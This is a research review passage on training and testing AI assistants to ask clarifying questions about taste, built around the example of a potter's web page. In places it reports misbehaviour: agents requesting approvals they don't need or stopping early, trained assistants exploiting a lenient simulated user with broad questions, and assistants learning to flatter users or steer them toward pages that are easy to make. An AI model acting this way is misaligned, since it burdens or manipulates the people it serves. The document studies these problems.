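Anthropic also publishes the standing instructions that Claude receives in its own apps. The November 2025 instructions told Claude Opus 4.5 to do its best with an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question in a reply. Under those instructions, Claude would give the potter a page in its first reply, perhaps with a question.

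The company's advice to users and developers puts more of the work on them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends specific instructions and compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know the workplace's customs. It suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because anything that confuses the colleague will probably confuse Claude too. This is a good test for missing facts, but a colleague who read "clean but warm" would not be confused and might build a page the potter didn't like.

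In *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) explains that the model falls back on a few default styles when it has no design direction, and that telling it to avoid a generic look mostly replaces one default with another. Osmani recommends listing specific things to leave out. The first item in the sample list is a cream or off-white background, like the one on the potter's pale page. If the user dislikes what the model chooses instead, Osmani suggests adding that to the list and trying again.

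This method replaces a question with a series of corrections. It suits someone who has seen enough of the model's pages to recognise its defaults. A potter making a first website would not know what to correct, and may mistake the cream background for a deliberate choice.

### Questions built into products

Some products give the assistant a set way to ask, such as the multiple-choice tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In early 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a form with up to four questions, each with two to four options and room for the user to type another answer. An option could include a preview, such as a mock-up of a layout, so the assistant could ask the potter "pale or dark?" in words or show a rough version of each.

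A form like this is quick to answer, but the model writes the options, and users of Adaptive Prompt Elicitation seldom typed an alternative. If Claude offers cream, ivory and sand, the potter may well choose one of them.

Claude Code also has a planning mode, in which it studies a task and proposes a plan before changing anything. The entry for *Claude Code* in the AI Agent Index compares this mode to a simple chatbot. With automatic approval on, the agent takes many steps alone and asks for clarification as needed.

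OpenAI's Codex, a rival programming agent, has a similar mode. In instructions for Codex published in early 2026, OpenAI divided unknowns into facts and preferences. It told Codex to look for facts in the project's files before asking about them. Codex was to ask about preferences early, because searching couldn't settle them, and to offer two to four options with one marked as recommended. If the user didn't answer, Codex was to follow its recommendation and record it in the plan as an assumption. Outside planning mode, OpenAI told Codex to strongly prefer making a reasonable assumption over asking a question.

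The distinction between facts and preferences fits the potter's request better than anything in the Model Spec or the constitution. A recommended option is less helpful in matters of taste, because the potter may mistake it for expert advice even though Codex has no real grounds for recommending cream. OpenAI wrote its instructions with software in mind, where a recommendation can rest on speed or reliability.

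A plan is a set of stated assumptions that the user sees before the work starts. ChatGPT has offered something similar in ordinary conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, could show a plan at the start of a response so that the user could redirect it partway through. A plan for a web page is more useful when its wording is specific. The potter would approve "a warm, uncluttered palette" whichever page they had in mind, but "dark brown background, heavy serif headings" gives them something to reject.

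Research tools ask questions before they start because each run takes a long time. When OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT in 2025, the tool usually asked the user a few questions and then searched the web for many minutes. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a separate model asked these questions, and the version developers could build into their own products did not include this step. Google's equivalent in Gemini drafts a research plan that the user can edit before the search begins.

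The same reasoning applies to slow design work. But a product that asks every time will also ask people whose requests were already clear.

### How often assistants ask

Earlier chatbots asked far less often than people do. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues took conversations between people, including lessons and emotional support chats, and had language models write one side's next turn. The researchers counted "grounding acts", the moves speakers use to check that they understand each other, such as clarifying and follow-up questions. The models were 77.5% less likely than people to produce one. The researchers also found that training on people's preferences between answers reduced these acts.

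Shaikh, Horvitz and others then examined real conversations with chatbots in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025). The chatbots asked for clarification about a third as often as people did, and made follow-up requests about a sixteenth as often. The human conversations came from a dataset in which one person played a clerk who booked hotels, restaurants and trains. Clerks need dates and numbers of guests to make a booking, so they ask more than most people would. The gap may therefore be smaller for other kinds of request. The chatbots also dated from 2023 and 2024, and companies have since replaced them several times.

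Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives more recent figures from 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Claude must therefore have asked in less than about 8% of turns on the simplest tasks.

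Anthropic also had Claude sort its reasons for stopping. The table adds what each kind might look like if Claude were building the potter's page.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | Equivalent for the potter's page |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | "Pale and airy, or dark and earthy?" |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | "Does the form work on your phone?" |
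| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | "What do you mean by 'warm'?" |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | "Can you log me in to your web host?" |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | "Shall I replace your old site now?" |

The most common kind of stop is also the easiest for the potter to answer. Questions about vague requests were rare by comparison, at 13% of stops. If that share also held on the most complex tasks, such questions came up in only about 2% of turns there. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different analyses.

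Anthropic takes the increase in questions on more complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as planning mode may affect the figures. The figures also don't show whether users' answers changed the result, and they come from Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

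Even if Claude judged complexity perfectly, it would not know from that alone when to ask about taste. The potter's page is one of the simplest things a programming agent can build, yet the request leaves almost everything about its appearance open. An agent that asks more as the work gets harder would ask a lot about a payment system with a detailed specification and little about a page meant to be "clean but warm".

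People's interruptions show how they deal with Claude's guesses. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and some of those interruptions presumably answered questions that Claude should have asked. Only 5% were to change the requirements. People with about ten sessions' experience interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. As people gained experience, they also let Claude act without step-by-step approval more often, in about 20% of sessions at first and over 40% by their 750th.

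So experienced users seem to prefer letting the assistant guess and stepping in when it goes wrong. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so a user who was watching could catch a mistake quickly. Programmers can also run tests to check a guess, while the potter has no such test for a colour scheme.

Not every assistant shares Claude's habits. In the *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* tests, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, and GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked when it could reason at length.

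Anthropic's advice to developers using its newest models is largely about unnecessary stops. Osmani reports that Opus 5.5 sometimes pauses during long tasks to summarise its progress, offer to continue or list choices that don't hold up the work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* describes similar early endings, which are more common when the model is set to think less, and includes advice for agents that request approvals they don't need. Few of these stops are clarifying questions, but the user still has to come back and reply.

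Both guides supply text that developers can add to keep the model working. Under Osmani's version, the model should stop and ask only when it can't continue without the user, or before it does something destructive such as deleting data. This is sensible for moving a payment system to new software, but on a design task it would rule out every question about taste, because an assistant can always pick a background colour and carry on. Osmani says the model also follows the opposite instruction, such as a request for a one-line plan before it starts. The potter could similarly write, "Ask me about the overall look before you begin, then finish the page without stopping."

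## Training an assistant to ask at the right time

Companies usually train assistants on people's ratings of single replies, and these ratings favour guessing. A rater reads a conversation and picks the best of several possible next replies, and training makes replies like that one more common. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why models so rarely ask. A question looks unfinished beside a complete answer, and its benefit comes a turn later, after the rater has chosen. Their argument would explain a finding by Omar Shaikh and colleagues that training on preferences between answers made models less likely to check what a user meant.

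Suppose a rater has to choose between the finished pale page and the question "Pale and airy, or dark and earthy?" A rater who likes pale designs will choose the page. One who prefers dark designs may choose it too, because it has text and a working booking form.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The other reply asked what the user wanted. A language model rated the code as more helpful. An automatic test gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code to test. When the researchers simulated the next two or three turns and scored the finished conversation, the question scored much higher, because the user's answers led to correct code.

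### Judging a question by the turns that follow

Zhang, Knox and Choi propose that raters answer the model's question and read its next reply before giving a verdict. Their experiments used simulated users instead of raters. The researchers took real Google queries, many of which had several acceptable answers, and created one simulated user for each answer. They ranked every candidate reply by the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected, and favored a direct answer over a question if the two tied. They then trained the model on pairs of replies using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one.

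For the potter's page, the method might simulate ten potters, of whom five want the pale page, three want the dark one and two would be happy with either. Delivering the pale page at once satisfies seven. Asking first satisfies all ten if their answers are reliable, and eight on average if an answer identifies the right page only 75% of the time. Even then, the method favors asking, although all ten potters have to answer a question that satisfies only one more of them on average. The rule about ties doesn't prevent this, because it excludes only questions that don't increase the number of satisfied potters.

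The method also suits questions of taste because it counts each user's verdict separately. Many rating schemes reduce several raters' opinions to a majority choice, which would record the pale page as correct and hide the three potters who wanted the dark one.

The researchers tested three small language models and scored from 0 to 100 how well the answers matched what each user expected. Llama 3 scored 24.8 when it answered directly and 31.5 after it learned from examples to ask a question every time. Further training on ratings of single replies left it at 30.9, while training on the outcome of the conversation instead raised it to 36.5. Across all three models, training on outcomes added 5 to 7 points, and training on single-reply ratings changed the score by −0.6 to 2.4 points.

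Deciding when to ask proved harder. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could either ask or answer. The Llama 2 version agreed with human labels about which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than random choices (52.1%). It did better at answering directly when its first answer would have been right (62%, compared with 55% for random choices). These experiments covered only short factual answers and a single clarifying question.

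### Three methods, 2024 to 2025

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had already rewarded questions for their later effect. GPT-4 invented 110 people with short biographies and, with each biography in view, wrote ideal answers to everyday requests. A small model then questioned a second model that played the person. It held ten conversations for each pairing of person and request, and the researchers kept the conversation with the highest score:

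score = log p(ideal answer | request, conversation)

Here p is the probability that the original model would give the ideal answer after reading the conversation. The researchers trained the model on the winning conversations and repeated the process. After two rounds, its answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. But GPT-4 generated the ideal answers by predicting what a person with a given biography would like. If it predicts that a bistro owner who enjoys jazz wants a dark website, this method rewards questions that lead to one.

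*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduced Reflection-DPO for the simulated breakfasts on which REVOIR was later tested. The method uses a "teacher" model that can see the user's preferences to train a "student" model that can't. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal and the student doesn't, the student drafts a question whose answer might have led it to add them, such as one about toppings. The question enters the training data only if it makes the student sufficiently more likely to take the teacher's action.

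With this training, the student satisfied 43% of new users' preferences, up from 34%. When the student learned only from the teacher's actions, that share fell to 17%, because the teacher already knows the preferences and so never asks. The training did not penalize questions, and the number the student asked per breakfast rose from 2.3 to 9.5, about four or five more than the number of relevant preferences.

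CollabLLM, the system that Wu and colleagues built, does put a price on conversation. A language model plays the user for a few more turns after each candidate reply, and the reply receives the average score of the conversations that follow:

score = quality of the result − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

The length is the amount of text in the conversation, λ (lambda) sets the penalty for it, and a language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. In simulated document writing, similarity to the target article rose from 32.2 to 36.8 out of 100. When 201 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with an assistant, CollabLLM raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4% compared with the original model.

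Writing is a matter of taste, so this study is some of the most relevant evidence from human participants. However, every participant had to continue for at least eight turns, which favors an assistant that asks questions. The study can't show what people would have preferred if they could have stopped after a first draft. On a separate set of questions about short texts, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. It also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%.

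### Rewarding the recovery of hidden details

In October 2026, Pranav and colleagues published a training method that rewards the assistant for recovering details they hid from descriptions of photographs. A language model first broke each description into details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each one. The researchers then hid some of the details, and another model wrote a short request from the rest. One request described a yellow caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a nearby light pole. Its eight hidden details included the blue sky, the sign's weathered surface and the black horse and buggy painted on the sign.

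The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, asked one question for each hidden detail and then wrote a full description of the image. The simulated user could see the original description, but had instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. A judge then applied the checks to the assistant's description, y. With k hidden details, the reward is:

r = (1/k) × Σ χᵢ(y), summed over the hidden details

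The check χᵢ(y) (chi) is 1 if the description contains detail i and 0 if it doesn't. If the assistant recovers six of the eight details about the caution sign, the reward is 0.75.

Each update subtracts the average reward of the 32 conversations about a request from the reward of each one:

Aⱼ = rⱼ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₃₂)/32

If the average is 0.5, a conversation with a reward of 0.75 has an advantage, A, of 0.25. Training makes everything the assistant wrote in that conversation more likely, including its private reasoning. A conversation with a reward of 0.25 has an advantage of −0.25, and training makes what the assistant wrote in it less likely. Because the average is subtracted, the assistant gains little from details it could have guessed. Most outdoor daytime pictures have a blue sky, so if all 32 descriptions include one, the average rises with them and no conversation gains an advantage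 from it.

The reward depends only on the final description, but it approximates the total value of information in the conversation. Each question is worth the expected result after its answer minus the expected result before the question. Adding these differences cancels the intermediate terms, leaving the expected result at the end minus the expected result without questions. The assistant's questions can't change that second term. This approximation assumes that the assistant makes nearly the best use of the answers.

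On 78 new requests, training raised the share of hidden details that the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the researchers barred it from asking questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after. Its guessing had not improved, so the gain came from its questions and how it used the answers.

Training also helped the people who copied photographs in the study described earlier. Over 456 sessions, they gave the trained assistant fewer answers than the untrained one, finished sooner and matched the target more closely. The trained assistant also generated about half as much text per session, including its private reasoning. Its advantage was not significant in sessions where people gave no answers or only one.

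These results show that the assistant learned what to ask, but they provide much less evidence about whether it learned when to ask. It always asked a fixed number of questions in training, and in the human study it kept asking until the participant stopped it or it reached 15. In further simulations, the trained assistants decided when to stop. They asked an average of 0.5 to 4.8 fewer questions per request than in the runs with a fixed number, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. A likely reason is that training had never rewarded or penalised a decision to stop.

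The researchers also trained a version with impatient users, who could quit at any point, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, while the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. The simulated users lost patience at random, however good the questions were. Real participants seem to have behaved differently, since they stopped sooner with the better assistant. Pranav and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, and that future simulated users should do the same.

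### What a reward for taste would need

Participants in the human study could look at the photograph whenever the assistant asked about it. The photograph never changed, and every question about it had a correct answer. Half of their opening prompts were at least 74 words long, while the potter described the style in three words, "clean but warm". Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that people often have uncertain or changing preferences, would accept some variation, or want the assistant to decide.

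A reward for taste would have to account for details the user doesn't care about. Under the hidden-details reward, the assistant loses an eighth of the score if it misses the blue sky, even if the user would have been just as happy with clouds. The researchers also calculated a version that weights details by importance, but a language model set the weights from the description alone, so they don't reflect what any particular user cares about.

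Leaving indifferent users out of training would teach an assistant to ask too often. In the original worked example, asking in words (an expected loss of 0.178) was better than guessing (0.204). If half of all potters would be happy with either page, the loss from guessing halves to 0.102, but the loss from asking falls only to 0.114, because every potter still has to read and answer the question. Guessing is now better, but an assistant trained only with opinionated potters would still ask.

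People also change their minds. A potter may ask for an airy page and then dislike it, so the reward should depend on how the potter reacts to the page, and ideally on how they feel about it some weeks later. Using the earlier notation, with c(q) for the burden of a question, a suitable reward would be:

r = U(θ, a) − Σ c(q), summed over the questions asked

Here θ stands for what the potter likes after seeing page a, whatever they said beforehand. Under this definition, if questions can change what people like, an assistant could raise its reward by steering potters towards pages that are easy for it to make. Scoring the page against the potter's preferences both before and after the conversation would reveal some of this steering, though a potter who had no view beforehand may have changed for good reasons.

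Measuring U is harder still. A judge can check whether a description mentions a horse and buggy, but the ready-made models that Zhu and colleagues tested were hardly better than chance at predicting which graphics most designers preferred. If a model like that scored the pages, the assistant would learn to produce pages that the model scores highly, whether or not users like them. Collecting real people's reactions to finished pages would be slow and expensive, because the training runs for the image task used about 150,000 simulated conversations. REVOIR avoids training by estimating the value of each question during the conversation, but it needs the same judgments about what users would like.

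### Putting a price on questions

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) penalized questions according to the effort of answering them. They made precise programming and research requests vague and gave the precise versions to simulated users. A question the user could answer from the precise request had no penalty. One that drew an "I don't know" had a penalty of 0.1, and one that required extra work, such as reading through code, had a penalty of 0.5. If every question was easy to answer, the assistant earned a bonus of 0.05.

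Each simulated user also had one of 20 preferences about the interaction, such as no questions or questions only at the start, and the assistant lost points for going against it. The table shows results, out of 100, on vague requests to find the parts of a program that need changing, averaged over 12 preferences from training and eight new ones.

| Rewards used in training | Accuracy | Sessions with little effort for the user | Sessions that followed the user's preference |
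|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39 | 44 | 69 |
| Task | 57 | 42 | 57 |
| Task and effort | 55 | 87 | 47 |
| Task and preference | 53 | 38 | 94 |
| All three | 56 | 76 | 89 |

Training on the task alone made the model less likely to respect people's wishes about questions, and adding a penalty for effort made this worse. A general penalty therefore doesn't teach an assistant to notice that one potter enjoys discussing typefaces and another wants to get back to the kiln. The combined reward did well on both measures and lost almost no accuracy. But users had stated their preferences, while most potters would reveal their tolerance for questions indirectly, for instance by answering "you choose" twice. The training also didn't penalize easy questions, however many the assistant asked, unless the user had a preference against them.

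*IntentRL*, which Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) published in February, penalises needless questions directly. It trains a small model to question users before a research tool starts a long search. The reward for a question that passes the checks is:

R = 2 × relevance + format

Relevance measures how closely the question resembles something the user wants but hasn't said, up to a maximum of 1. The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for more. If the question repeats an earlier one, strays from the user's interests or merely restates the request, a penalty P replaces the relevance score:

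R = −2 × P + format

P is 2 for the first repeated question and 4 for the second. A perfect question earns 3 points, the first repeat loses 3, and the second loses 7.

Removing the penalties did not change the model's score on prepared dialogues, but in live conversations with a simulated user, the share of questions that matched a hidden wish fell from 36% to 13%. A test that examines one turn at a time can therefore easily miss needless questions.

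Better questions also led to better reports. With OpenAI's research tool, reports scored 36.6 out of 100 without any questions, 40.3 with the tool's own questions and 44.9 with IntentRL's. IntentRL learned what to ask, but Luo and colleagues fixed the number of questions at nine. The researchers in the image study also decided how much their model asked. Going from three questions to nine uncovered more of what users wanted, but going to twelve made the reports worse. Someone waiting half an hour for a report may put up with nine questions, but a potter who wants a web page probably won't.

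Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the two decisions separately. To judge what the assistant asked, an unchanging copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log p(correct answer | with reply) − log p(correct answer | without reply)

Training adds 0.3 to the assistant's score when it asks about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear request. Answering a clear request directly doesn't change the score. On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. The same model, given only written instructions to ask when necessary, asked about 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones.

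This is the most direct training for *when* to ask, but it needs someone to label each request as ambiguous or clear. A question about a company's losses is ambiguous if the table covers two years, whoever asks it. "Clean but warm" needs a question only if the potter would mind getting the wrong page. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) similarly points out that what is ambiguous to one user may be clear to another. Labels for taste would therefore have to be specific to both the user and the request.

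Penalizing an assistant for the number of questions it asks is easy but crude. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that help people with a series of tasks, divides accuracy by 1 plus the rate of asking. If a robot gets 60% of tasks right without asking, then a robot that asks on half of them has to get 90% right to earn the same score. That may be fair when a question interrupts someone's work, but it is far too strict when the user only has to answer "pale" or "dark".

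*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate the effort each question demands of the user. The rating is higher if the wording is difficult or the answer isn't worth the user's trouble. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human annotators agreed with the measure about which took more effort 75% of the time. In customer service tasks, limiting assistants to between one and three questions cut the measured effort by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers cut the effort by another 13%. This suggests that an assistant can do without most of its questions, at least where the remaining ones concern facts about an order or a booking.

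### How the training can go wrong

A trained assistant may ask questions out of habit, whether or not the answers will help. In an extreme case, Andukuri and colleagues found that a model trained only to ask good questions could lose the ability to answer and keep asking questions indefinitely. They prevented this by including the model's own final answers in its training. Milder cases are harder to remove. One participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

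Rewarding a question for seeming good probably encourages such habits. In *SpeakRL* (2025), a language model judges the quality of the assistant's clarifying questions. A judge like this can recognise a clear and relevant question, but a clear and relevant question about typefaces can still make no difference to the potter's page.

Rewarding results doesn't fully prevent stock questions either. After training, the assistant in the image study often opened its questions the same way, as in "What specific details should be included in the visual style". The simulated user was supposed to give one detail at a time, but 31% of its answers contained two or more hidden details, so broad questions earned high rewards. Pranav and colleagues checked for cheating and found that nearly all of these details fit the question's topic. A person looking at a photograph can also answer such a question easily,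 but a potter with no picture in mind would have to invent the details, which the assistant would then treat as preferences.

A test from *STaR-GATE* could help detect ritual questions. *STaR-GATE* replaced the user's answers with those of a different invented person. The ideal response still became more probable during training, though it remained much less probable than with the right person's answers, so some of the improvement came from information that would help almost anyone. If a potter's page were equally good with a stranger's answers, the questions would have revealed nothing about the potter's taste. A training program could subtract the score with a stranger's answers from the score with the user's own.

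Rewarding an assistant for user satisfaction risks teaching it to flatter. Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but checked the result less and accepted more faulty recommendations. An assistant trained on such ratings could learn to ask questions just to make users feel understood. CollabLLM's score has a similar weakness, because engagement can add as much as a full point whether or not the conversation improves the document. The assistant might ask the potter, "Should the page reflect the care you put into every piece?" Nearly every potter would say yes, so the answer wouldn't help the assistant choose a background.

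Satisfaction is still worth measuring because it is part of what makes a result good in matters of taste. It would be safer to measure it after the user has used the page for a while. It would also be safer to include practical faults in the tests, as Zheng and colleagues did, so that a pleasant conversation can't make up for a broken booking form.

An assistant can also adapt too closely to its simulated users. To guard against this, Zhang, Knox and Choi used one model to play the user in training and a different one in testing. Andukuri and colleagues found that their assistant still improved on the original when other models played the user. But different language models may share unrealistic habits, such as answering every question patiently and consistently. A separate problem is whether simulated users resemble real ones closely enough to test an assistant.

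The image study measured similarity to the target in the same way for simulated users and for people, so their results can be compared directly. The trained assistant's advantage over the untrained one was between 0.04 and 0.20 with simulated users, depending on the conditions and on whether the researchers compared texts or images. With people, it was between 0.01 and 0.03. Some of this drop must come from the task, since people wrote long opening prompts that left the assistant less to find out. Pranav and colleagues propose using human studies like theirs to find errors in the simulation and correct them before the next round of training.

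## Testing whether an assistant asks and guesses well

Matters of taste have no correct answers to test an assistant against. The nearest substitute is what the user reports liking, and that changes. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5, then rate 45 of them again more than two weeks later. A system that had learned from an interview and the person's other ratings made predictions that were, on average, closer to the person's first ratings than their second ratings were.

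Abe and colleagues suggest that an AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self, but part of this result is simple arithmetic. Suppose each rating is a stable liking plus random variation. Two ratings differ because of the variation in both, while a perfect prediction of the stable liking misses a rating only by the variation in that one. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the perfect predictor's average error is 1/√2, or about 71%, of the average gap between two ratings. Researchers testing taste should therefore ask people more than once and not expect any assistant to match a single answer every time.

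Counting how often an assistant asks is easier, but it shows little about whether the assistant asks at the right times. If half the instructions were complete, an agent that asked about everything would ask about every vague one but decide correctly only half the time. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask, did best of several methods on both measures. Its agent asked about 86% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and complete. Other methods with similar asking rates differed considerably in how often they decided correctly.

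*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated people. On information tasks, where users most often left requirements out, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%. But of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. Compared with runs of the same task without a question, runs with one went better for four models and worse for five.

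Even a count of an assistant's questions depends on what qualifies as a question. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts any explicit request for information, approval or permission that the task needs, whether or not an answer follows. "I can make a darker version if you like" would probably not count, although it may help the potter as much as a question. To estimate the benefit of asking, the benchmark scores each run that asked as the average of three runs with full instructions. This assumes that the question brings out all the missing information, an assumption that the *PersonaCUABench* figures make doubtful.

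### Four measures

A test could measure how well the result fits the individual by showing the user two pages, unlabelled and in random order. The assistant made one for this user and the other, from the same request, for someone with different taste. Then:

fit = (times the user picks their own page + ½ × times they have no preference) / comparisons

A fit of 0.5 means the assistant has not adapted its pages to individuals. It may still have given everyone the same excellent page, so the user should also compare their page with the assistant's default.

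*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* reports a similar experiment. Six people compared images without knowing how the researchers had made them. Images tuned to the viewer's own taste scored 1,065 on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, while images tuned to another participant's taste scored 1,038 and untuned images 1,016. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps mean people would choose the image tuned for them over an untuned one about 57% of the time, and over one tuned for someone else about 54% of the time. Nearly half of the improvement over untuned images came from changes that suited other people too, and a test without the images tuned for others would have made it all look like personal taste.

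An effort-adjusted score subtracts the user's trouble from the quality of the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculated it for their tests on ambiguous factual questions as:

S = Q − α × (questions + corrections)

Q is the quality of the final answer, from 0 to 1, and α (alpha) is how much one more question or correction must raise Q to be worthwhile. The researchers who built the assistant REVOIR compared it with other methods across a range of α values. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR came first when α was above 0.008 if the first answer was final, or above 0.002 if users could correct it. When α was zero, another method came first.

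The formula treats "pale or dark?" and a request to redo the whole page as equal trouble. For design work, separate weights are better:

S = Q − α₁ × questions − α₂ × corrections − α₃ × sets of drafts

Regret is how far an assistant falls short of the best available policy:

regret = (highest average S among the policies tested) − (the assistant's average S)

An assistant should be compared only with policies that use the information it had. If it builds a pale page for a stranger who turns out to love dark ones, it guessed wrong, but it may have made the best decision it could with that information.

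Calibration measures whether the assistant's confidence matches its success. Before delivering a page, the assistant records a probability p that the user will prefer it to the main alternative. If o is 1 when the user does and 0 when they don't, the Brier score is:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between an assistant's reported confidence in its guesses and the results, counting a right guess as 1 and a wrong guess as 0. Lower scores are better. An assistant that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.24. If it always reports 90% confidence instead, it scores 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always reporting 50%. Such overconfidence would also make it ask too little.

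### Benchmarks with hidden preferences

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can draw out a user's preferences while planning a trip. The simulated user gives only an outline at first. Its preferences, such as direct flights or a king-sized bed, come from a list of 82. When the assistant asks about the right part of the trip, the user hints at a preference, for instance by mentioning a tightly packed schedule. The user also volunteers a hint if the conversation stalls. The assistant then chooses from prepared lists of flights, hotels and so on. The best option scores 1, any other that meets every preference scores 0.8, and the rest score 0.

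The researchers ran the test twice, once allowing a single choice for each part of the trip and once allowing several, of which only the best counted.

| Model | Score, one choice | Preferences revealed | Score, several choices | Preferences revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 27% | 0.71 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 30% | 0.67 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 34% | 0.61 | 42% |
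| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.21 | 32% | 0.39 | 17% |

GPT-4o more than doubled its score while learning roughly half as much about the user. Qian and colleagues attribute such gains to guessing and covering many options. An assistant that shows the potter several drafts would benefit in the same way, so a test has to count the time the potter spends looking at them against the assistant. Newer models have replaced all four in the table. The preferences are also requirements rather than tastes, because anyone can check whether a flight is direct.

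Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, came closer to taste in prose. They took problems from ten existing tests, mostly of mathematics, science and general reasoning, and gave each problem to simulated users who wanted different kinds of explanation. One might want plain words and reassurance, another technical terms. The assistant could take up to five turns to ask about this. For an answer r, the score is:

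PrefAlign(r) = Σ wⱼ × gⱼ(r), summed over the preferences that matter for the problem

Here gⱼ is a language model's rating of how well the answer meets preference j, and wⱼ is that preference's share of importance. The researchers then placed each model between its own generic answers and the answers it gave when it knew every preference:

NormAlign = 100 × (score after asking − generic score) / (score with full knowledge − generic score)

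The result was negative in 61 of 210 combinations of model and test, meaning that answers given after asking suited the user less than generic ones. The highest result was about 40. Models asked about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But the ratio can exaggerate small differences. If full knowledge raises a rating only from 4.0 to 4.1, an answer rated 3.9 scores −100.

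*PrefDisco* tested 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Language models invented the preferences and decided which ones mattered for each problem. Those decisions agreed with the majority of three human annotators 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model may therefore lose points for failing to ask about something a real person wouldn't care about.

More recent benchmarks cover longer relationships and more practical tasks. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), each simulated user has three lasting preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as short answers with the main points at the end. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether an assistant remembers such preferences instead of asking again. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, found that agents worded their questions well but often failed to recognise when they needed to ask. Some of its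 questions concern taste, such as which colour of an item to buy, but the benchmark assumes that the user already knows the answer, which a user with vague preferences may not.

### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users tend to be more helpful than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared several simulators with people and concluded that the simulators put assistants in "easy mode". When GPT-4o played the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with about 15% of people's. Another simulator put nearly twice as many identifying details in each message as people did. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulated users often politely tried another approach.

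*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that conversations with simulated users and with people had a similar number of turns and words per turn, so length doesn't always distinguish them. But simulated users included polite phrases in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions in 19%, compared with 10% for people. Telling the simulated users to be less polite reduced some of the differences in results. *TRACER* (2026) reports that Gemini and Doubao models playing customers in customer service conversations gave too much information at once in 78% to 87% of cases, while real customers are brief and reveal things gradually.

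These habits probably make open-ended questions look better than they are. A real potter may answer "What style do you have in mind?" with "not sure, something nice", whereas a simulated one will patiently write a paragraph about light and texture.

People are also less consistent than a written profile, as the repeated photograph ratings show. Simulated users, by contrast, make things up. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. If a simulated potter who prefers dark pages answers "pale", the assistant loses points for doing what the potter asked. A real potter might make the same mistake, but a test should include such mistakes only as often as real people make them.

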